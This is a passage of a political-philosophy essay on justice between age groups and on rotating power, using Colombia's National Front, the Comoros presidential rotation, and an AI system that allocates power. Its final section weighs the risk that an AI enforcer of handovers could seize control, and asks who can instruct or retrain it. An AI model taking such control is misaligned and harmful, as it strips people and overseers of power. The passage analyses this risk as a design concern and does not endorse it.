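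Lippert-Rasmussen points out that, apart from segregation, the city as described doesn't clearly contain any of the unequal relations on Bidadanure's list. It may make them likely, but he doubts that something is unjust merely because it makes injustice likely. He also imagines two people who can each shoot the other at any time. He thinks each dominates the other even though they stand as equals, so inequality can't be what makes domination wrong in itself. Bidadanure replies that domination requires a lasting hierarchy, and that the power to harm each other is ordinary human vulnerability.

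His first point is especially relevant to a table of bits, because two different systems could produce the same 1, 3 and 1. One might give middle-aged people more training and travel, while the other lets them decide where the old live and whether the young may leave home. Only the second clearly puts some age groups under another's command. To apply Bidadanure's view, a designer would need to know whose decisions control whose options, which the number of bits doesn't measure.

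### Complete lives with a minimum and a second chance

Gosseries (2023), in *Complete Life Equality, Sufficiency And Efficiency*, focuses on whole lives and adds fewer guarantees at each age than Bidadanure does. He accepts a basic minimum at every age, even if it makes lifetimes less equal. But he opposes also guaranteeing a normal range of opportunities at each age, because different plans need opportunities at different times. A professional footballer needs them early, while someone who plants slow-growing trees has to be patient. A generous guarantee could also force middle-aged people to earn more to pay for it, which would limit their own plans.

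This concern also counts against the AI system's allocation, which imposes the same path on everybody and gives the footballer only 1 bit during the years that matter most. A system could instead guarantee everyone 1 bit in each stage and let them add 2 more bits wherever they liked. The footballer might choose 3, 1 and 1 bits, and the tree planter 1, 1 and 3. Both would have 5 bits over their lives, and the gaps between them would reflect their own choices.

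The footballer may regret the choice at 50. Gosseries proposes a principle he calls revisability, under which people shouldn't always have to live with the consequences of early plans for the rest of their lives. Justice may require society to give them the means for a new start at intervals, even if they are above the basic minimum. A person with only 1 bit has little room for a new start, because they can only carry on as before or do one other thing. If a new start at 60 raised the footballer from 1 bit to 2, the lifetime total would be 6 instead of 5. Gosseries accepts that new starts can conflict with equality between lives and may limit what other people can do. He suspects that they would interfere less than a second guaranteed minimum, depending on how often people could have them.

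He also denies that a complete-lives view has to ignore the shape of a life. If the aim is to raise the lowest lifetime total as far as possible, some shapes will be better because they produce higher totals. Suppose 2 bits in youth let people acquire skills that give them 3 bits in middle age and 2 in old age. Everyone's total would rise from 5 to 7, so this aim would favour the change without a separate rule of prudence.

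Bidadanure answers that several ways to divide resources within a life may still be equally good by this standard. For example, 1, 3 and 1 bits rank the same as a steady 1.67, because both add up to 5. She also worries that people use efficiency to excuse inequality, and prefers to keep efficiency and equality separate so that conflicts between them remain visible.

### When the rules change before a turn comes

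The AI system takes sixty years to give one birth cohort (people born at about the same time) everything it has promised them. Daniels limits his argument to institutions that distribute resources over people's whole lives. If such an institution ends early, some people will have accepted a stage of life with less power without reaching the stage with more.

Suppose everybody had 1 bit at every age before the system began. A younger cohort is 20 when it starts, and an older one is 40. After twenty years, new rules may replace the allocation. The table compares two replacements. In both, the bits held by one person from each age group still add up to 5.

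| Rules after the first twenty years | Younger cohort | Older cohort |
|---|---|---|
| The same allocation continues | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 |
| 1.67 bits at every age | 1 + 1.67 + 1.67 = 4.33 | 1 + 3 + 1.67 = 5.67 |
| 3 bits in youth, 1 afterwards | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 |

The last row is the worst for the younger cohort, who miss the strong stage because they are too young for it under the old rules and too old for it under the new ones. People who turn 20 when the rules change will have 3, 1 and 1 bits, so the cohorts on either side of the younger cohort both get 5 bits in total.

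The second row shows that even a change to perfect equality at every moment can create inequality between lives. The time-slice order ranks an immediate change higher than a slower transition, but the complete-lives order ranks the slower transition higher. For the first twenty years after the change, old people could keep the 1 bit they expected, the newly young could have 1.67 bits, and the cohort in between could have the remaining 2.33. After that, everybody would have 1.67. Each cohort would then total 5 bits over a lifetime, but inequality between age groups would last twenty years longer.

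If the number of bits available stays the same, no transition can fully make up for a switch to 3 bits in youth. Either one cohort has to lose 2 bits, or planners have to spread that loss over several cohorts.

Rapid change weakens the argument that the young will get their turn later, because it makes that turn less likely to come. If there is a 5% chance each year that new rules will replace the allocation and leave the younger cohort with 1 bit, the allocation has only a 36% chance of lasting until they turn 40. Their expected power at that age is about 1.7 bits, not 3. The older cohort already has its 3 bits, so it is the younger cohort that risks never reaching the strong stage.

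Change can also make the exchange unequal when the rules stay the same. Daniels considers an old person who can't have dialysis because of an age limit and complains that dialysis didn't exist when they were young. He replies that every cohort misses the best treatments at some age but has better access to whatever exists at other ages. He concedes that the exchange looks less favourable if technology improves very rapidly. Suppose new technology raises the power of the middle-aged from 3 bits to 4 in the next generation and leaves the old at 1. People who had 2 bits more than the old when they were middle-aged will then have 3 bits less than the middle-aged when they are old themselves.

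Daniels expects any long-term scheme to contain mistakes, and thinks it can be stable only if people believe that it treats cohorts fairly and that others will correct its errors. In a later chapter, *The prudential life-span account of justice across generations* (1996), he adds that rapid changes in a population's age profile cause tension between birth cohorts as well as between age groups. An AI system would face a similar problem, because young people would have to believe that every later version of the system, and everyone with authority to change it, would keep a promise made decades earlier.

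Individuals can also miss their turn even if the rules stay the same. Bidadanure discusses people who move to another country halfway through life. Someone who leaves a country that favours the old for one that favours the young may be disadvantaged in both, and she thinks fairness over a whole life could justify compensating them on arrival. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that everybody ages only if age means the number of years since birth. If the AI system decided who counted as middle-aged by testing health or skill, some people might never qualify and would have 1 bit at every stage.

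Guaranteed minimums, priority for people who are weak now, and equal relations between age groups don't depend on anyone getting a turn at power later, so all three still protect the younger cohort if the rules change. Bidadanure makes this point about her relational principle, which applies to newcomers however long they have lived in the country.

### Why less power in childhood is easier to accept

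Most people think that children should have less power than adults. As Gosseries observes, denying teenagers the vote causes far less outcry than denying it by sex or skin colour probably would. Part of the justification is that children may lack the maturity for some decisions. Compulsory schooling is also justified because children learn readily and have many years to use what they learn. If a year of school reduces a child's power by 1 bit for that year and increases it by a tenth of a bit in each of the next sixty years, the child gains 5 bit-years overall. Both orders can count that gain, but the time-slice order also counts the gap between children and adults as a defect.

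Unlike the AI system's treatment of young adults, school gives children abilities that they can keep when the rules change, though some skills may become obsolete. A 25-year-old with 1 bit has only the promise of 3 bits at 40, unless the restriction also teaches them something useful. Low power in old age can't lead to later gains of this kind, because no later stage of life remains.

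## Rival groups that hold office in turn

Young people get their turn by growing older, but a party or region out of office gets its turn only if those in office hand over power. Colombia and the Comoros have written such turns into their constitutions. Colombia's two main parties alternated the presidency for sixteen years and then ended the arrangement on schedule. In the Comoros, an archipelago off East Africa, the presidency was to rotate among three islands, but a president changed the rules three years before the next island's turn.

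### Colombia's National Front

Liberals and Conservatives in Colombia had long fought each other, and the violence spread across the country after an assassin killed the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948. In 1953 General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla overthrew the Conservative president, Laureano Gómez. When Rojas tried to stay for another term, a general strike followed, and a military junta replaced him in May 1957. By then Gómez and the Liberal leader Alberto Lleras Camargo had met in Spain to discuss sharing power. Voters approved their plan, known as the National Front, in a referendum that December.

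The parties agreed to alternate four-year presidential terms and to split government posts and both houses of Congress equally. In the congressional elections of March 1958 the Liberals won 58% of the vote and the Conservatives 42%, but each party got 40 seats. Voters could influence only which faction of each party filled its seats.

The Front was originally to last twelve years, or three terms, starting with a Conservative, so one party would have had two terms and the other one. When the Conservatives couldn't agree on a candidate, the parties let a Liberal go first and extended the Front to sixteen years, which gave each party two terms. The Liberal Lleras Camargo took office in 1958, followed by a Conservative, a Liberal and another Conservative.

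The agreement excluded everyone who belonged to neither party, so outsiders ran as Liberals or Conservatives. Rojas founded a movement, the National Popular Alliance, and ran for president as a Conservative in 1970, when it was the Conservatives' turn. Officially he lost to Misael Pastrana Borrero by about 64,000 votes, with 39.1% against 40.7%. His supporters alleged fraud, and some of them joined a new guerrilla group, the 19th of April Movement, named after the date of the election. Many other Colombians had stopped voting, and about 60% of the electorate stayed at home in the 1966 presidential election.

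In 1968 the parties agreed to dissolve the Front gradually. They competed openly for the presidency from 1974 but divided government posts equally until 1978, and the winner continued to give the loser a share of posts until 1986. By then the old violence between the two parties had died down, but several guerrilla movements had formed.

### The Comoros presidency

The Comorian constitution of 2001 rotated the presidency among Grande Comore, Anjouan and Mohéli. Terms were four years at first and were later extended to five. In 2002 and 2006, voters on the island whose turn it was narrowed the field to three candidates, and the whole country then elected one of them. A candidate from Anjouan therefore also needed support from the other islands.

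The presidency first passed from one island to another in 2006, when Azali Assoumani of Grande Comore gave way to Ahmed Abdallah Sambi of Anjouan. The Constitutional Court struck down an attempt to postpone Mohéli's election until November 2011, and Ikililou Dhoinine of Mohéli won the presidency at the end of 2010. Grande Comore's turn came again in 2016, and Azali returned to office.

Anjouan was due to supply the next president in 2021, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. But in July 2018 Azali held a referendum on a new constitution that let a president serve two five-year terms in a row. The German broadcaster DW reports that the opposition called for a boycott and accused him of trying to cement his power. Officially, 92% voted in favour. According to Reuters' *Comoros leader says wins vote to extend presidential term limits*, Azali had suspended the constitutional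 court, and the opposition argued that no referendum could be legal until he restored it. He then won an early election in March 2019.

The old constitution, excerpted in the PA-X database of peace agreements as *Comoros's Constitution of 2001* (2001), prohibited revising "the form of the organisation of the Union". Whether this rule protected the rotation is open to interpretation, and Azali had suspended the court that could have decided.

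The presidency still rotates between the islands, though many observers thought the referendum had ended the rotation. Freedom House, which rates political rights around the world, wrote that the new constitution had abolished it. Under Article 52, as translated in Constitute Project's *Comoros 2018* (2018), the rotation continues, and each island can now hold the presidency for at most two five-year terms in a row. International IDEA's *Electoral system for the president* gives the same article as the rule in January 2025. The referendum therefore postponed Anjouan's turn by eight years, from 2021 to 2029.

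*Azali Assoumani sur TV5 monde* (Kemba, 2026) reports that Azali said in an interview on 15 November 2026 that the rotation still holds and that 2029 is Anjouan's turn. He ruled out his son as a successor because his son isn't from Anjouan. In a national holiday speech four months earlier, Azali had named political reforms among his priorities for the coming years, according to allAfrica's *Comores* (2026), so the rules may change again before 2029.

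The table compares how long each island will have held the presidency by 2029 with how long it would have held it if presidents had served single five-year terms from 2016 onwards and the islands had kept the same order.

| Island | Years in office, 2002–2029 | With single five-year terms from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Grande Comore | 17 | 9 |
| Anjouan | 5 | 10 |
| Mohéli | 5 | 8 |

Anjouan can catch up only if its turn comes in 2029 and lasts for two terms. In that case, Mohéli will have waited 23 years by the time it gets the presidency back.

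### The chance that a turn comes

Somebody who holds office this year may be able to use it to stay in office, but people can't use their happiness this year to stop others from being happy next year. This is a reason to treat turns at power differently from turns at welfare. Wealth lies in between, because the rich can buy influence.

Suppose that under Turns, where A has 3 bits and B has 1 before they swap, B's turn comes with probability p. If it comes, there is no lifetime gap. If it doesn't, the result is fixed dominance, with a gap of 4 bits. The expected lifetime gap is 4 × (1 − p) bits. Under Small gap, where A has 2.5 bits and B has 1.5 throughout, the lifetime gap is 2 bits. So in the complete-lives order, Turns ranks above Small gap only if p is greater than one half. Comparing people's expected totals gives the same result as comparing their actual ones here, because A never ends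 up behind B.

The threshold rises with the number of handovers. Suppose there are four terms, as in Colombia, each handover happens with probability p, and a group that refuses to leave stays for good. The expected lifetime gap is then 4(1 − p)(2 + p + p²) bits, compared with 4 bits for Small gap over four periods. Turns now has the smaller expected gap only if p is more than about 0.68.

In the time-slice order, Turns and fixed dominance tie whatever the value of p. If the bits are fixed in advance, a time-slice score gives an AI system no reason to protect B's turn.

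Under Heitzig and Potham's forward-looking measure, doubt about the next turn reduces B's power immediately. In the earlier example, where six of eight goals are open only to whoever is in charge, a person who is sure of the next turn has 3 bits of power while waiting, if we ignore the delay. If the next turn has only an even chance of coming, each of the six goals counts as a quarter of a goal, giving the person about 1.8 bits.

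Colombia's parties also divided posts at each moment, so the party out of office loses less if a handover fails. Suppose this halves the advantage of holding office, so that A has 2.5 bits and B has 1.5 in period 1, and they swap in period 2 if the handover happens. The table shows the expected lifetime gap in bits for this policy, "Shared turns", and the other two.

| Chance that B's turn comes | Turns | Shared turns | Small gap |
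|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0% | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If the handover fails under Shared turns, the result is the same as Small gap. Shared turns therefore can't do worse than Small gap in the complete-lives order, and the two tie in the time-slice order because both have a gap of 1 bit in each period. This assumes that a group that refuses to leave the presidency still respects the division of posts.

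Dividing posts may also make handovers more likely. A party that gives up the presidency but keeps half of Congress and half of the government's posts loses less, and the waiting party already has people in office who can resist a delay. All three handovers between Colombia's parties happened on time. The Comoros also shared posts, with vice-presidents from the other islands, but the president appointed them, and the reforms that followed the 2018 referendum abolished their posts. Two countries are too few to establish a rule, but a share of power that the current holder can take away seems unlikely to protect the next group's turn.

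### Turns longer than a working life

Parties and islands outlive their members, so equality between two groups doesn't guarantee equality between people's lives. Suppose two groups take turns being the stronger one and everybody works for forty years. If turns last twenty years, everybody spends half their working life in the stronger group, whenever they start. If turns last sixty years and people start work at a steady rate, one person in six spends a whole working life in the weaker group, and another one in six spends it in the stronger group. If members of the stronger group have 3 bits of power each and members of the weaker group have 1, two such people of the same age end up with 120 and 40 bit-years, even though their groups are equal over the full 120-year cycle.

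Nobody in the Comoros has to wait that long, but longer turns make people's lives less equal. With single five-year terms, somebody who works for 40 years spends between 10 and 15 of them under a president from their own island. If every island uses both of its terms, the range is 10 to 20 years.

People who want the office can wait most of a career for it. Article 53 sets a minimum age of 35, so someone who is 34 at the second election of their island's turn would have to wait 25 years, until age 59, for their island's next turn. The same article lets people run for any island where they have relatives by birth or have lived for the previous ten years. Once they have chosen an island, they can't run for another, so family ties to two islands don't give anyone two turns.

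Most islanders will never be president, and a president from their own island may do little for them. If the table has one row per island, it records 3 bits for Anjouan during Anjouan's turn, but a fisherman there may have no more options than he had the year before. A designer who takes the complete-lives view has to measure how the turn affects the fisherman's own options.

Azali argued that the old rotation made long-term priorities difficult to set. Longer turns do let a president carry out longer plans, but they also increase the power of whoever is in office and make everyone else wait longer, and Azali was in office when he proposed them.

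### Whether commanding later makes up for being commanded now

In *Politics*, Aristotle reports that where governments exist to protect the equality of citizens, people think it right to rule by turns. He compares a ruler to the steersman of a ship, who works for the good of everybody on board and benefits only because he is on board too. He writes that citizens used to expect each of them to serve the public in turn and look after the others' good, but that by his time they no longer did.

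On this view, whoever is out of office already benefits from the way others govern, so there should be nothing for a later turn to repay. Aristotle's argument therefore supports taking turns at governing for the common good, but not the case of the lords and peasants, who take turns exploiting each other.

Modern republicans, who trace their idea of freedom to ancient Rome, focus on what a ruler is able to do. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination as another agent's power to interfere in a person's choices more or less at will. He gives the example of an employer who could fire people for speaking out about politics but lets them speak freely at election time. He argues that the employees have latitude but aren't free, because they speak only with the employer's permission. By this standard, a peasant under a kind lord is dominated today, and reversing their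 roles next year only means that the peasant will dominate the lord.

Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper problem is hierarchy. In *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (2022), he argues that people's rights against invasion and their interests in a better life don't explain some common political complaints. He suggests that these complaints rest on a claim against being inferior to another individual. If so, extra welfare wouldn't settle them.

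In Pettit's account of this view, people can be inferior because they are under somebody's power, have less power than others over third parties, or have lower status. But inferiority also requires that the stronger person exercises or endorses the advantage, or that the weaker person submits to it. It must be possible to say which of the two ranks higher. When people swap places, the answer depends on the period we consider. If A and B swap places next year, A ranks above B this year, but neither ranks above the other over the two years together.

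Lippert-Rasmussen (2019), in *Is it unjust that elderly people suffer from poorer health*, describes a form of relational equality that considers the longer period. In the central case, which Cass quotes, you serve me for the first forty years, I serve you for the next forty, and we both know this throughout. This knowledge changes our relationship even while one of us is giving the orders.

Cass sees two ways this knowledge could help. The master has a reason to behave well, because the servant will be in charge later and could take revenge. The servant also has less reason to feel like a lesser person. Cass mentions a variation Lippert-Rasmussen suggested, in which both people forget at every swap that they have ever changed places and don't know that they will again. That arrangement seems worse, even though the orders and the years are the same.

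Still, Cass rejects the idea that two people could relate as equals by each collecting 40 "power points". People who care about equal relations don't regard power over others as a benefit everyone should get a share of. If the master may restrict the servant's movements or friendships without penalty, the servant is dominated even if fear of revenge keeps the master from doing it.

Fear of revenge can also lead a master to cancel the servant's turn, because handing over power becomes more dangerous the more harm the master has done. The restraint that Cass describes works only while the master expects that turn to come. Alternation between masters therefore seems less likely to last than alternation between officeholders with limited powers, who can leave without much to fear.

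Cass gives a harmless example of two flatmates who each do all the housework in alternate years because it is more efficient. One serves the other, but both agreed to it, and neither can interfere with the other's basic liberties. They can plausibly count as equals over the two years. A useful test for larger groups is whether the people out of office can stop abuses without waiting for their own turn. Colombia's Liberals had half the seats in Congress while a Conservative was president, a protection that supporters of Rojas lacked, so the Liberals came much closer to the flatmates than to the peasants.

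The Comorian system let people on every island vote for the president, whichever island the candidates came from, so they had a share of power even during another island's turn. This matters for the kind of equality discussed in Kolodny (2014). *Rule Over None II* defends democracy as part of relating to one another as equals, not as a way of giving people what they want.

Sambi's case is less reassuring. In the November interview, Azali said he had answered a letter from Sambi about leaving the country for medical treatment, and that they still had to agree on where the government would send him. Sambi was president for five years, but that doesn't make him any less dependent now on Azali's cooperation to see a doctor abroad.

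### An AI system that enforces the turns

In 2010 the Comorian court protected Mohéli's turn, but in 2018 the president suspended the court. An AI system that controlled access to government accounts or other essential services could be harder to suspend. It could transfer that access to the next group on the agreed date, even if the current holders objected. If such a system raised the chance of a handover from 60% to 95%, the expected lifetime gap under Turns would fall from 1.6 bits to 0.2.

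But a system that can force A to leave can also refuse to let B in. Suppose the enforcer might take over in period 2 and leave both people with 0 bits. A and B would then have lifetime totals of 3 and 1. After subtracting half a bit for every bit of gap between them, that outcome scores 3. Turns scores 7.2 without the enforcer and 7.9 with an enforcer that stays within its role. The enforcer is therefore worth having only if the chance of a takeover is below one in seven, and that threshold would be lower if A and B remained powerless after period 2.

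A measure of inequality between A and B wouldn't reveal this danger, because two people with 0 bits each are equal. The enforcer's power doesn't appear in the table either, which has rows only for people.

Heitzig and Potham's measure would register a predicted takeover, but if the system is predicted to honour every turn, the measure counts all the options that come with those turns. Pettit's employees would likewise score well under an employer who was certain never to fire them. The measure captures what the system will allow, while republicans also ask whether anybody could stop the system if it changed course. On Pettit's account, people can be dominated without knowing it, though the dominating agent must be aware of its power. If an AI system can be such an agent, it could dominate both A and B even while keeping perfectly to the schedule.

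On Kolodny's view, as Pettit presents it, only natural persons can rank above other people, so nobody could be socially inferior to the enforcing system, but they could be inferior to the people who can instruct or retrain it. If the group in office controls the system, it offers no protection against that group and may make it easier for the group to stay in office. If the developer controls it, both groups depend on the developer.

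Some asymmetries of power may not involve any identifiable superior. Elena Icardi finds an account of them in the work of Dorothea Gädeke, who calls them systemic domination. Kolodny answers in *Replies* that Gädeke is really describing a hierarchy of status. Under either description, an automated system could determine two groups' access to office without any particular person being responsible for its decisions.

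One response is to require both groups' consent for any change to the enforcer. The rule for disagreements is then crucial. If each handover needs both groups' approval, the group in office can stay by withholding its approval. If the handover happens automatically unless both groups agree to delay it, neither can block it alone. A fixed rotation is easy to check, since anybody with a calendar could see that the enforcer had missed a date, whereas perpetual voting needs a record of everybody's past wins.

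Joint control still protects only the groups that share it. If Colombia's two parties had controlled such a system in 1970, it would also have guarded the presidency against everyone else, and both would have had a reason to keep it that way. The National Front at least had an end date. An enforcer could also expire on a set date unless the whole electorate, including people who belong to neither group, votes to renew it.
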